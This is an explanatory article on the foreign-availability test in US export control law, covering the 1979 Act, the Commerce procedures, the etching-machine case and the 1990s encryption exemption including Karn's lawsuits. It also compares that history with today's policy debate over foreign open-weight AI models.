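# Foreign availability in US encryption export policy and in the debate over foreign open-weight AI models

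## What does it mean to say that a controlled technology is available abroad?

In US export policy, foreign availability means that buyers can get a comparable item from non-US sources in quantities that make a US export control ineffective. The argument against controlling such an item is that if Washington forbids a US company to sell it to a rival country, and a foreign company sells the same item, the rival will still get it and the US company will lose the sale to a foreign competitor.

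Almost nobody disputes the basic claim that controlling a technology does less to keep it from buyers who can get it abroad. Congress put a version of this claim into the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the 2018 statute that is now the basis for controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. According to its statement of policy, which Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019) reproduces, controls that one country applies alone to items "widely available from foreign sources" generally do less to keep users from getting them. Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021) write in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, a report for Congress, that such controls can also put US firms at a disadvantage.

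It is hard to decide whether a foreign product is "the same product" as an American one. A foreign machine may be slower, come without service, or exist in too few copies to matter. Americans have argued over this for machine tools, high-performance computers and, through the 1990s, encryption software. They are now arguing over it again for AI, since Chinese developers publish models not far behind the ones US companies sell.

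### Licenses, lists and reasons for control

An export license is the government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. Most exports don't need one. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include the Commerce Control List, a detailed technical list of items that may need a license. BIS's *Part 730* explains that an exporter looks up the item on the list and then checks the destination against a country chart. Whether a license is needed may also depend on who the buyer is or how the buyer plans to use the item, and virtually everything sent to an embargoed country such as Cuba needs one. The State Department keeps a separate, stricter Munitions List for military items, and that list included most strong encryption until the end of 1996.

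"Export" includes shipping goods abroad, sending non-public data abroad electronically, and showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The last two matter for software, which can leave the country without a physical shipment.

Fergusson (2005), in *The Export Administration Act*, put the control list at about 2,400 items. In fiscal 2004 BIS reviewed 15,534 license applications, worth about 2% of US exports. It approved 84% of them, denied 2% and returned the rest. Denials alone are a poor measure of the burden, because business representatives also complained that licensing delays kept Chinese companies from asking US firms to bid.

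Each control has one or more official reasons. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 742*, national security controls cover items that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country in a way that harms US security. Foreign policy controls serve several aims, including regional stability, crime control, fighting terrorism and stopping the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Most listed items are controlled for both kinds of reasons.

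A good foreign substitute undermines national security controls more than foreign policy controls. If a control is meant to keep a radar component away from an army, an equally good component from another supplier defeats it. A government that refuses to sell police equipment to a repressive regime may instead want to avoid being the supplier, or to get something in return for lifting the ban. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) described the denial of exports as an attractive source of political influence, and a ban may still send a political message when the goods are on sale elsewhere. The formal procedure for finding foreign availability therefore covers items only to the extent that they are controlled for national security reasons.

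### Encryption and key length

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a string of ones and zeros called bits, can read it. An eavesdropper who knows the method but lacks the key can try every possible key, which is called a brute-force attack. Each added bit doubles the number of keys to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. A computer that could try every 40-bit key in an hour would need about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key, and nearly four million years to try every 75-bit key.

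Because of this arithmetic, the dispute centered on key length. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the State Department's general policy was to allow exports of commercial encryption with 40-bit keys. The US government's own standard for unclassified data used 56 bits, and IBM had finished a cipher with a 128-bit key in 1971. In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) recommended that businesses use at least 75 bits for data in use at the time and at least 90 bits for new systems that had to hold for twenty years, according to IEEE's 1996 notice of the report. They had been hired by the Business Software Alliance, an industry group on one side of the dispute. Still, a 75-bit key has about 34 billion times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, so even a large bias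 in their estimate would not change the conclusion that 40 bits was too short.

The government preferred short keys because US intelligence agencies read foreign communications, and strong encryption makes that harder. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) described a conflict between this intelligence gathering and both the security needs of legitimate US businesses and the markets of the companies that might supply that security. Companies also complained that building one product for Americans and a weaker one for everyone else was unworkable.

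### Open and closed model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what it does. Training a leading model is expensive, but anyone who has the resulting files can copy them. The developer of an open-weight model posts those files for anyone to download and run. Sharma (2026) points out in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that a user can then keep the file forever and run it on its own machines, beyond the vendor's reach. Open weights can still come with conditions. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 in July 2026 under a license that requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the files and sells access over the internet, so it can refuse a request or cut a customer off.

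A company that exported an encryption program in the 1990s gave customers the working product, while a developer selling access to a closed-weight AI model gives them only its output. A government that wants to restrict such a model can restrict the files, the service, or both, and a foreign substitute for one may be a poor substitute for the other. A foreign ministry that wants to run a model on its own computers, without any vendor seeing how it is used, gets little from an American subscription, however good the model is. A small firm without suitable computers may find a free model file less useful than a subscription. There is also no single number, as key length was for encryption, for comparing a foreign AI model with an American one.

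### Three uses of one phrase

People mean at least three things by foreign availability, and evidence that settles one of them may do little for the others.

In law, foreign availability exists when the Secretary of Commerce determines that it does. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out the procedure in *Part 768* of its regulations. A company that wants a control lifted, or a denied license granted, submits evidence about the foreign item, such as catalogs, trade articles, photographs and eyewitness depositions. BIS assesses whether the item is good enough, plentiful enough and obtainable by the country in question. If the Secretary finds that it is, the national security control is lifted or the license is granted, unless a foreign policy reason prevents it or the President overrides the result on national security grounds. The finding applies only to a specific item and destination,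 but officials cannot simply ignore its consequences.

Officials can also consider foreign products without this formal process. When BIS reviews an ordinary license application for an item under national security controls, it generally looks at whether the same or comparable items are freely available abroad, along with the buyer, the destination and the intended use. In this review, foreign availability is one factor among several and does not require officials to approve the application.

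Most of the public debate has been about the futility argument, a looser claim that controls on this technology do not work and the government should therefore drop them. Its proponents address Congress or the White House, and no official has to make a finding. According to Fergusson, US industry argued around 2000 that countries of concern would buy from other suppliers, and that foreign firms would win the markets, spend the profits on research and erode the US lead. Purchasing managers at Daimler Chrysler Aerospace, the European manufacturer, had reportedly been told to rely less on American components because of licensing delays. If that report was right, the controls were helping to create the foreign competition that made them ineffective.

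Some opponents of looser controls held that American computers came with better networking and service, often at a better price, so a foreign machine with similar specifications was a worse purchase. Others disagreed with industry about the sequence, arguing that the United States had to adopt controls first and then persuade its allies to follow, which it could hardly do while loosening its own rules. Gary Milhollin, an advocate of tighter controls, warned the Senate that a foreign availability test would permit the sale of whatever a hostile country could buy from a rogue supplier. The argument about quality implies that controls have some effect now, because the foreign substitute is inferior. The argument about allies implies that a control could be worth keeping even if it does little now, because allies might join later, and a survey of what is on sale this year cannot settle whether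 they will.

The futility argument also combines two claims, that the control denies the rival nothing and that it costs US sellers a lot, and either could be true without the other. If few foreigners want a product, controlling it may be useless but cost US sellers little. A control that does keep a technology from an army may be worth having even if the technology's makers lose a lot of money.

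The risk argument concerns how much more harm people could do if a technology were released than they could otherwise. If equally capable tools are already in circulation, the release may add very little. The argument applies even when nobody is selling the technology, as when a developer gives model weights away, and the people of concern may be domestic criminals as well as foreign armies.

That difference is hard to measure, and small additions can add up. The Clinton administration took roughly this view of encryption. According to the Congressional Research Service, it argued that the government should not help strong encryption spread, even though foreign versions existed. A criminal who could find a good foreign program with some effort might never bother, but would use one that came with the computer. The legal procedure follows a similar logic in barring the Secretary from granting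 a series of individually modest licenses that together would give a country enough of the item to undo the control.

A foreign model might match a restricted US model at everything except finding flaws in software, where it is much weaker. A company that only wants a customer-service assistant will use the foreign model, so the argument that the control is futile looks strong for commercial uses. For a government worried about cyberattacks, the missing ability is the whole reason for the control, so the foreign model does little to show that releasing the US one would be safe. The foreign model would probably also fail the legal definition of foreign availability, which requires comparing the two on any attribute relevant to the purpose of the control.

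### What publication changes

People often confuse foreign availability with the rule on published material because they defend both by saying the technology is "already out there." Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software or technology generally falls outside the EAR once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. A library copy, a paper handed out at an open conference, or a file on a public website can be enough.

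The exemption for published items depends on whether the item itself is public, not on whether a foreigner makes a substitute. If a US programmer posts an ordinary program online, it can leave the EAR even though no other country has anything like it. A US company that keeps its program under restricted license does not get the exemption, even if ten foreign firms post equivalents. In the same way, a Chinese developer that posts its weights has published only its own model, so a US developer with a closed-weight model gains no exemption and has to rely on one of the arguments about substitutes.

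The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* gives encryption software special treatment, basing the control on what the software can do, regardless of any ideas its code may convey to a reader. Publicly available source code, the human-readable form of a program, is now outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), though anyone publishing code with non-standard cryptography must notify the government. The compiled program that a computer runs is outside the EAR only if it is also publicly available and its source code meets those conditions.

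### The encryption puzzle

In 1998 the Clinton administration allowed exports of 56-bit encryption products to nearly all countries after a one-time review. By January 2000, after a technical review, companies could export encryption of any key length to non-government buyers everywhere except seven countries that Washington listed as supporters of terrorism. It is less clear why the government relaxed the controls. The popular account is that good foreign encryption was on sale all over the world, the controls were hurting only Americans, and the government eventually gave up.

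The legal test for foreign availability had almost no part in the retreat from encryption controls. While strong encryption was on the Munitions List, the governing statute did not require officials to consider foreign availability. Then, as most of it was about to move to the Commerce Department, Clinton (1996), in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, ordered that the foreign availability provisions would not apply to it. The Secretary of Commerce could still consider foreign products, but did not have to act on what he found. Officials therefore had no legal duty to relax the controls because of foreign competition. They may have chosen to do so for that reason, but the main cause may also have been something else.

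## What did the Export Administration Act require when a product was available abroad?

The Export Administration Act (EAA) of 1979 required officials to act on foreign availability for most goods under national security controls, but not for encryption. Once the Secretary of Commerce found that a rival country could get a comparable product elsewhere in large enough quantities to make the US control ineffective, he could no longer require a license for the US product. The President could keep the control, but then had to negotiate with the supplying governments to end the supply.

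Few products left the control list this way. The General Accounting Office (GAO, 1988), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Commerce's Assessment of the Foreign Availability of Controlled Items Can Be More Effective* that by July 1987 the Commerce Department had opened 35 assessments, finished nine and lifted controls on two products because of foreign availability.

### How the test changed between 1977 and 1985

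Until the early 1970s, US law let the government control exports regardless of what other countries sold. In the Export Administration Amendments of 1977, Congress barred the President from imposing national security controls on goods that he determined were available abroad without restriction, in "significant quantities" and in quality comparable to American goods. He could still impose a control if he had adequate evidence that not having it would harm national security, but he then had to start negotiations with the supplying governments.

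Two years later Congress put almost the same sentence into section 4(c) of the *Export Administration Act of 1979* and extended it to foreign policy controls. The word "significant" was a problem because a quantity can be significant without being enough to meet demand. Suppose a Japanese firm sold the Soviet bloc 500 machine tools a year, while the bloc's arms factories needed 5,000. Those sales would be significant, but an American control could still keep many machines from the factories. Read literally, section 4(c) would have barred the control anyway.

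In 1985 Congress replaced "significant" with "sufficient" in section 4(c) and required the foreign supply to make controls "ineffective in achieving their purposes," according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *General provisions* (2000). Under the new wording, 500 machine tools would no longer be enough. The change made section 4(c) less useful to exporters, but it mostly brought it into line with section 5(f), the more detailed provision on national security controls, which had referred to sufficient quantities and ineffective controls since 1979.

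Congress also made changes that helped exporters. Under the 1979 text, an applicant's uncorroborated claim that a product was available abroad was not sufficient evidence. The amended Act, as reproduced in *Principal Statutory Authority for the Export Administration Regulations* (2001), required the Secretary to accept a written claim supported by reasonable evidence unless reliable evidence contradicted it. Reliable evidence could include a physical examination, an informed expert opinion or intelligence.

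### National security and foreign policy controls

Three sections of the amended Act dealt with foreign availability, and they differed in how firmly they bound the government.

| Section | Type of control | Effect of a finding | How the control could survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4(c) | National security and foreign policy | The President could not impose the control | The President had adequate evidence that going without it would harm national security or foreign policy |
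| 5(f) | National security | The Secretary could not require a license | The President determined that going without it would harm national security, and negotiated with the suppliers |
| 6(h) | Foreign policy | The Secretary had to approve license applications that met all other requirements | The control fulfilled a treaty or other international agreement |

Section 4(c) was a general rule that took effect only when the President, or an official acting for him, determined that the goods were available abroad. It gave exporters no way to request that determination. Section 5(f) let them claim that goods were available abroad, and it required the Secretary to keep foreign supplies under review even if nobody made a claim.

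Section 6(h) set a slower process. The matching provision in the 1979 Act only required the President to seek other governments' cooperation in controlling comparable goods. The amended version allowed six months for those talks. If they failed, the Secretary had to take foreign availability into account, and to approve licenses if he found that denying them would be ineffective. He could decide whether to remove the product from the list.

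Part 768, the Commerce Department's written procedure for assessing foreign availability, covers only national security controls. An exporter could therefore prove that a foreign product made such a control pointless and still need a license on foreign policy grounds.

Congress was stricter about national security controls that the United States maintained alone. Under section 5(c)(6) of the amended Act, these controls expired after six months unless renewed. The Secretary could renew a control for six months at a time if he had determined that there was no foreign availability, and the President could renew it twice if he was actively negotiating for other countries to adopt it. This put the burden on the government to show that the product was unavailable abroad, whereas under section 5(f) a control stayed in place until someone showed that the product was available.

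### From a claim to a decision

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* (Part 768) lets anyone file a claim that a product is available abroad. A company that wants the bureau to reverse its refusal of a license application must file within 90 days. Technical advisory committees, which are panels of industry and government experts on a class of products, can certify that a product in their field is available to a rival country. The Secretary can also start an assessment without a claim.

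Besides catalogs and similar documents, a claimant can submit sales receipts, shipping papers, or a statement from a named official of the foreign firm that it legally can and would sell the product to the country in question. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also asks how many units the firm makes and which American parts they contain. Each criterion usually requires more than one piece of evidence. BIS explains in its guidance for claimants that it returns unsupported claims with its reasons.

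If the evidence looks good enough, BIS publishes a notice that it is starting an assessment. It asks the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies for information, including an analysis of the destination country's military needs. It then recommends a decision to the Secretary. For an exporter's claim, the Secretary has four months from the start of the assessment to decide and a fifth month to publish the result. Advisory committees get an answer within 90 days. Assessments that the Secretary starts have no deadline.

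The process could also include consultation with US allies, who coordinated their export controls with the United States through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) from 1949 to 1994. Lifting a control on sales to the Soviet bloc without consulting them would have undercut this coordination. The amended Act allowed up to four months for the consultation, for a maximum of nine months in all. If the Secretary missed the deadline for publishing a decision on an exporter's claim, he could no longer require a license for the product.

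### The four criteria, applied to an etching machine

A claim has to meet four criteria: the foreign product must be available-in-fact, come from a non-US source, exist in sufficient quantity and be of comparable quality. For example, in a 2014 case, SEMI, a trade association of equipment makers, filed a claim about anisotropic plasma etching machines that were under national security controls. Chipmakers use these machines to cut patterns into silicon wafers. The machines cut mostly straight down, with little sideways erosion, which allows finer patterns.

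The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014) described the machines as designed to make features of 65 nanometers or less, with results that varied by no more than 10% across a wafer, excluding at most the outer 2 millimeters. The bureau asked the public for the names and models of comparable machines made in China.

A machine is available-in-fact to China if a Chinese factory makes it or if China can get it from a third country. Receipts from Chinese chipmakers would be good evidence of this, and an unsold prototype would be weak evidence. If the only comparable machine came from Japan, and Japan also restricted its sale to China, a claim of foreign availability would fail unless the Secretary found Japan's restrictions ineffective. Under the amended Act, he could not assume that those restrictions worked merely because the machine was on a Japanese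 control list.

A non-US source has to be a seller outside US jurisdiction. BIS looks for evidence that the foreign manufacturer has no financial or administrative link to an American company, and for a list of the machine's parts and where they come from. A Chinese machine could fail this test if it depended on American vacuum pumps that needed a license, because the US government might be able to stop production by withholding the pumps.

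How much counts as sufficient for a rival country depends on its military needs. If China's military suppliers needed 40 etching machines and the Chinese manufacturer could provide only ten, a claim of foreign availability would fail. If the manufacturer could provide 50, the claim could succeed even if China's commercial chipmakers wanted another thousand. An American company might therefore win a finding of foreign availability even if its foreign competitor could supply only a small share of the market. Evidence that a country is not trying to buy the product in the West also supports a claim, since it suggests that the country already has enough.

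Quality is probably the easiest criterion to argue about. The foreign machine has to meet the specifications on the control list and be similar in function, technological approach, performance, ease of maintenance, service life and any other attribute relevant to the purpose of the control. A Chinese machine that could make 65-nanometer features but varied by 15% across the wafer would not meet the specifications. One that met both specifications but broke down every week might fail on maintenance. BIS accepts comparisons by independent laboratories, trade publications and buyers, and a sample of the machine would also help. BIS can also compare the finished products, in this case the chips.

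SEMI's claim succeeded. In February 2015, five months after opening the assessment, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) announced that foreign availability existed. It also gave the State Department a proposal to remove the machines from the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser group of countries that replaced CoCom. That May, the Bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) made the machines, and the related software and technology, eligible for an exception for exports to civilian users. This first practical result was narrower than full decontrol, but it provided much of what a company selling to commercial chipmakers would want.

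### One license or the whole control

An exporter can ask for approval of a single license that BIS has refused, or for removal of the control. Suppose BIS refused to let an American company sell three etching machines to a Chinese factory. If a Chinese manufacturer could supply three such machines, the refusal would accomplish nothing, even if that manufacturer could not meet all of China's military needs. The Secretary of Commerce would normally have to approve the sale, but only for the machines, country and quantity in the application. The Secretary would then decide whether to assess the control as a whole.

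The Secretary cannot use this route to approve a license so large that it alone would defeat the control. In the example, a license for 40 machines would give China's military suppliers all the machines they needed. For the same reason, the Secretary cannot approve a series of smaller licenses that would together have that effect.

Once the Secretary lifts national security controls on a product because of foreign availability, he must also lift them on similar products that perform no better. For example, if etching machines for 65-nanometer features no longer need a license, it makes little sense to require one for similar machines that can only make 90-nanometer features. The rule does not cover more advanced machines, and their manufacturers would have to make a separate case.

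### Ineffective for what purpose?

The Act defined the purpose of national security controls as limiting other countries' military potential, so the Secretary had to decide whether a control still kept militarily useful items from the country in question. Lost American sales, however large, could not make a control ineffective in this sense. Claimants could include an estimate of the economic cost, but that cost was not one of the four criteria.

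A control can also be partly effective. A foreign machine might do the same job but cost three times as much, or come without spare parts. The amended Act let the Secretary consider cost, reliability, maintenance, durability and scale of production, so he did not have to base his decision only on whether a foreign machine existed. Congress did not specify how much extra cost or delay justified keeping a control, so two honest officials could disagree about the same machine.

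Foreign policy controls are harder to assess because their purposes vary, and a symbolic control can serve its purpose even if foreign sellers supply the same goods. The President had to report the purpose of each control to Congress. In its July 1987 review, *Assessment of Commerce Department's Foreign Policy Report to Congress*, GAO noted that some of the controls in these reports were symbolic and largely unenforceable.

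The amended Act urged the President to look for other ways to show displeasure when the target country could buy the product elsewhere at little or no cost. It suggested talking privately with foreign leaders, making public statements, withdrawing ambassadors and reducing the number of diplomats the country could have in the United States. But the Act used only the word "should", so he could still impose an export control.

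### The override and the duty to negotiate

The President can keep a control through a national security override. If the case began with an exporter's claim or on the Secretary of Commerce's own initiative, the head of any agency can recommend an override. If the President agrees, BIS must publish the President's reasons and an estimate of the economic impact, and two congressional committees must hear why the control is important enough to keep. If the case began with an advisory committee, only the Secretary can recommend an override. An exporter can appeal a finding that there is no foreign availability, but not an override.

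The 1979 text required the President to start negotiations with the supplying governments but did not limit how long he could keep the control. The amended Act gave him six months. He could add up to twelve more if he certified to Congress that the talks were making progress and that dropping the control would still harm national security. If the product was still available abroad when that time ran out, the Secretary could no longer require a license.

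An override could therefore delay decontrol by at most 18 months unless the United States persuaded the foreign supplier's government to adopt a similar control. This rule fits the Act's preference for joint controls and partly answers the objection that a foreign availability test lets the least careful supplier set American policy. The answer is weaker when the supplier is the rival country itself, because the United States could ask Japan to stop selling machine tools to the Soviet Union but could hardly ask the Soviet Union to stop making its own.

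### How often the procedure led to decontrol

Five of the nine cases that Commerce had finished by July 1987 ended with no license requirement, but foreign availability was the official reason in only two. Those two involved automatic wafer saws, which cut silicon wafers into chips, and a type of uncooled infrared laser detector. In the other three, involving floppy disks and two kinds of laboratory spectrometer, the department decided that its existing rules did not require a license after all. It found no foreign availability in the remaining four cases, which involved hard disk drives, aerial film, office telephone switches and machines for aligning the masks that chipmakers use.

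More findings followed over the next few months. According to GAO, Commerce decontrolled some ship propellers in September 1987 and published positive findings on wire bonders, which attach fine wires to chips, and on jig grinders, which are precision machine tools. It also decontrolled a farm chemical in January 1988.

The counts depend heavily on the date chosen, because 26 of the 35 assessments were still open in July 1987. In ten of those, Commerce's analysts had drafted a finding of foreign availability and the Defense Department had responded, but Commerce had not published a decision. Defense had responded more than three years earlier in one of these cases and more than two years earlier in two others. The analysts thus believed that foreign products were undermining many more controls than the number of decontrolled products suggests, but GAO did not judge whether they were right.

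Delay was a serious problem throughout the program. Commerce's own standard for exporters' claims was 90 days, but the nine finished assessments took an average of 16 months, and one unfinished case had been open for 47 months. An unfinished assessment kept a control in place, as an override would, but did not require a published reason or negotiations. The 47-month case had already lasted more than two and a half times as long as an override could. Controls could also remain after a positive finding. Commerce announced in July 1986 that wafer saws were available abroad and dropped the license requirement for sales to non-communist countries within a week, but it took another eight months to get CoCom's agreement and lift the requirement for the Soviet bloc.

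The delay arose partly because foreign companies did not readily share details of their products and Commerce's Office of Foreign Availability had only 19 staff in May 1987. Disagreement with Defense was the other cause. Officials in the office told GAO that Defense often disputed positive findings and had never opposed a negative one. The law required Commerce only to consult Defense, but GAO concluded that Commerce was reluctant to go ahead without Defense's approval. Commerce denied this and argued that fully considering Defense's evidence best served national security. Neither department fully shared its evidence with the other. Commerce offered to let Defense read the files at its offices, but Defense wanted photocopies.

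Defense asked the President to use the override in four cases. He declined in three, which concerned jig grinders, wire bonders and 16-bit microcomputers. But Commerce did not publish its finding on wire bonders until September 1987, about eleven weeks after the White House had told it to begin decontrol. Defense had meanwhile produced new information that it believed disproved the finding. The microcomputers were decontrolled in October 1987 through a wider CoCom review of computers, and by early 1988 Commerce had still not published a finding of foreign availability for them. Counting only formal findings therefore leaves out some cases in which foreign competition may have helped loosen a control.

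Companies made little use of the program at first. Only ten of the 35 assessments came from industry claims, and seven of those had begun after March 1987. Company officials told GAO that industry would not use the program actively unless it produced decontrols. It had produced few, so companies had little reason to spend money documenting competitors' products.

Exporters who thought Commerce had ignored the law could also expect little help from the courts. Cordell, in *Judicial Review under the Export Administration Act of 1979*, an appendix to the National Academies' 1991 study, explained that the act exempted most of the department's decisions from ordinary court review. An exporter could sue to make Commerce decide a license application on time, but Commerce could then deny the license. A court could intervene if the department violated a clear and mandatory provision, but it would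 usually send the case back for another decision. In 1990 Congress passed a bill that would have opened more of these decisions to review, but it died when President George H. W. Bush did not sign it. Even the House version would have kept courts from reviewing discretionary decisions about which products belonged on the control list.

The Office of Foreign Availability had closed by 2005. Fergusson quotes William Root, who wrote a book on US export controls and attributed the closure largely to the "meager results" of all the work done in the 1980s and early 1990s. BIS's Office of Technology Evaluation took over the assessments. An older version of that office's web page listed notices from only one assessment, the etching machine case.

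The program still formally exists, and the Bureau of Industry and Security invites exporters to submit claims under the old procedure on its current web page, *Foreign Availability Assessments*. As of June 2026, that procedure still provided for consulting CoCom, which dissolved in 1994. It also still classed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, now NATO members, as "controlled countries" along with Russia and China.

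## Why did that requirement not apply to encryption?

Until the end of 1996, most strong encryption fell under a statute that had no foreign availability test. When President Clinton moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which had to apply the test to other goods, he ordered the department not to apply it to encryption. Members of Congress introduced several bills that would have made foreign availability a legal factor in decisions on encryption exports, but none passed.

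### A munition with no foreign availability test

The Arms Export Control Act lets the President decide which items are "defense articles" (U.S. Code, *Control of arms exports and imports*). The State Department, acting for the President, put those items on the Munitions List. The list included tanks, body armor, radar and cryptographic software that could keep information secret. An ordinary commercial program met that last description even if all its buyers were banks and law firms.

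According to the Congressional Research Service, the statute did not require officials to consider foreign availability in licensing decisions. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised the State Department on how an export would affect security and on whether a product belonged on the list. Even if an American company showed the department a German catalog offering the same cipher, the department did not have to compare the two products or explain why the German one did not matter.

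The company could also ask the State Department to rule that its product belonged under the Commerce Department's looser controls. By the early 1990s, the State Department had moved nine narrow types of encryption to Commerce's control, including the kinds used in cash machines and smart cards. It added a faster procedure for mass-market software in 1992. Strong general-purpose encryption mostly stayed on the Munitions List.

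Philip Karn, an engineer in San Diego, tried this procedure in 1994. He first asked about *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code for several ciphers, and the State Department answered that the book was outside its control. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same source code. The department ruled that the diskette was a defense article.

Karn appealed twice. The U.S. Department of State (1994) rejected the first appeal partly because the source code was "of such a strategic level as to warrant continued State Department licensing." When the U.S. Department of State (1995) rejected the second, Assistant Secretary Thomas McNamara wrote that failing to control such code would jeopardize national security. The department did not discuss in either rejection whether people abroad could already get the code. McNamara also reminded Karn that Congress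 had barred courts from reviewing which items the President designated as defense articles.

### Karn's first lawsuit

Karn sued anyway, but district judge Charles Richey (1996), in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, dismissed his claim that the ruling was arbitrary. Karn had argued that the bar on court review covered only the general descriptions on the Munitions List, so courts could still decide whether a particular diskette fit one of them. Richey found this reading strained. The Export Administration Act (EAA) barred most court review of controls on goods with only a potential military use, and he thought it would be strange for Congress to allow more review of controls on weapons. He also worried that under Karn's reading every disappointed exporter would sue.

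The bar did not cover constitutional claims, so Karn raised foreign availability in a First Amendment claim. He argued that source code was speech and that restricting his diskette accomplished nothing, because the ciphers on it were either widely available abroad or so weak that the NSA could break them. Richey assumed that the code was protected speech. Under the test he applied, the government could still restrict it for reasons unrelated to its content if the restriction served an important interest and was no broader than necessary.

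Richey declined to consider whether foreigners already had the ciphers, though the question seems to matter a good deal to that test, since a control that denies nobody anything does little to serve any interest. The President had decided that the spread of encryption products would harm the United States, and Richey thought that judgment stood even though such software was available on the internet. Even if this was a factual dispute, he wrote, it was "not one into which this Court can or will delve."

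Richey added that Karn could not genuinely dispute that foreign intelligence sources would have more cryptographic products available if the government lifted the control. That was probably true, but it would be true of lifting almost any export control. Richey treated the availability of one more product as reason enough for the control, whereas the EAA required officials to ask whether that product would make a difference to a country that could already buy comparable ones.

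### The order of November 1996

Less than eight months later, Clinton moved encryption to Commerce, except for products designed for military use. The move would have brought encryption under the foreign availability test, so Clinton exempted it in the order on two grounds. He had determined that exporting these products could harm national security and foreign policy "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" from foreign sources. He had also determined that the government could not disclose the facts about foreign availability publicly or submit them to court review without revealing or implicating classified information.

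He named section 4(c) of the EAA and most of section 6(h), along with "all other analogous provisions." That phrase covered section 5(f), which let exporters challenge national security controls with evidence of foreign products. The Secretary of Commerce could still consider foreign availability when deciding whether to grant a license or lift controls on a particular product, but did not have to act on it.

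A president cannot normally suspend part of a statute by executive order. But the EAA had expired in August 1994. Clinton had kept its provisions and the Commerce Department's regulations in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 statute that lets presidents regulate foreign trade during a declared emergency. The foreign availability provisions applied only because of his order, so he could presumably order exceptions to them.

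Karn's lawyers, Bass and Cooper (1998), argued in *Plaintiff's Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* that a president had no power to extend an expired statute. The same argument had already failed in the mathematician Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the encryption controls. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that she could not review whether the President had exceeded his emergency powers by moving encryption to Commerce. Congress revived the EAA from November 2000 to August 2001, so exporters could better argue that the exemption conflicted with a statute in force. But by then they could sell encryption of any key length to most foreign buyers and had little reason to sue.

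Clinton also made it harder for the Secretary of Commerce to relax controls by himself. Five other agencies, including the Defense and Justice departments, could review license applications for encryption. Justice, which wanted police to be able to read criminals' messages, got a vote on the committees that settled disputes over these applications. The White House warned that encryption would return to the Munitions List if the new controls proved inadequate.

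### The December rule and its bargain with industry

Commerce put the order into effect on December 30, 1996, with an interim rule in the Federal Register (1996). The rule created a category of "encryption items," which the department controlled for national security and foreign policy reasons, and required a license to export them anywhere except Canada. The mandatory foreign availability procedures did not apply to any of these items.

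The rule also made exporting easier for companies that adopted key recovery, in which someone other than the user keeps a spare key or another means of decrypting the data. Police with legal authority could then read a suspect's messages without the suspect's knowledge. After a one-time review, companies could export key recovery products of any key length to all but seven countries. They could also export 56-bit products without key recovery until the end of 1998 if they committed to building or marketing key recovery products. Commerce renewed this permission every six months if the company had met the milestones in its plan.

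Encryption's exemption from the foreign availability test was important to this bargain. Suppose a company wanted to export a 56-bit program without building key recovery, and knew of a comparable Swiss program. Under the usual test, the company could have filed a claim and perhaps won the right to export without promising anything. Under the exemption, it had to accept the government's terms or go through ordinary licensing, where officials could choose whether to consider the Swiss program.

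The exemption was still in the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations as of June 2026. Under § 768.1(b), encryption items that moved from the Munitions List under the 1996 order are not subject to "any mandatory foreign availability review procedures." The exemption does not cover products that had already moved to Commerce, such as the encryption in cash machines.

Karn's case is one example of how Commerce treated evidence of foreign availability under the order. In July 1997 he asked the department to rule that his diskette did not need a license, partly because the source code was on the internet. The department refused in August, and Under Secretary William Reinsch rejected an appeal in November. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Defendants' Second Motion*, Commerce responded both times to the point about foreign availability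 by simply repeating Clinton's determination that exports could do harm even where comparable products existed. Bass and Cooper complained that Commerce had invoked the order without using the discretion it allowed. They seem to have been right, judging by the government's own account, although Karn was asking how Commerce classified the diskette and had not applied for a license to send it to a particular buyer.

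### Could exports do harm when foreign products existed?

Clinton's first ground is plausible, and the government's lawyers gave several reasons for it in Karn's case. A diskette could reach people without internet access. According to the NSA's deputy director, Barbara McNamara, serious users were less likely to trust free programs from unknown websites because the programs might contain bugs or viruses. The existence of a foreign product also did not show how many people used it or how well it worked.

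The lawyers also used Karn's experience to show that small obstacles mattered. Karn had scanned the code for Triple DES, a strengthened version of the US standard cipher, from Schneier's book. He had to correct errors five times before the program worked, and finding the last one took him another hour. Most people would presumably prefer a working diskette. But this argument compared a diskette with a book, and someone who could download the same file from a foreign website would have nothing to scan or correct.

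Most of these reasons are arguments that the foreign product was not comparable or that too few people could get it. The ordinary test already allowed for both. If foreign programs were full of bugs, for example, Commerce could have found that they failed the quality criterion and kept the control. The government needed the exemption only when the foreign product was just as good and just as easy to get, and its reasons were weakest in those cases.

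The best argument for controlling exports even in those cases is that people who would never seek out a foreign program might use encryption built into popular American software. The four criteria account for this poorly because they compare products and supplies rather than people's habits in using software.

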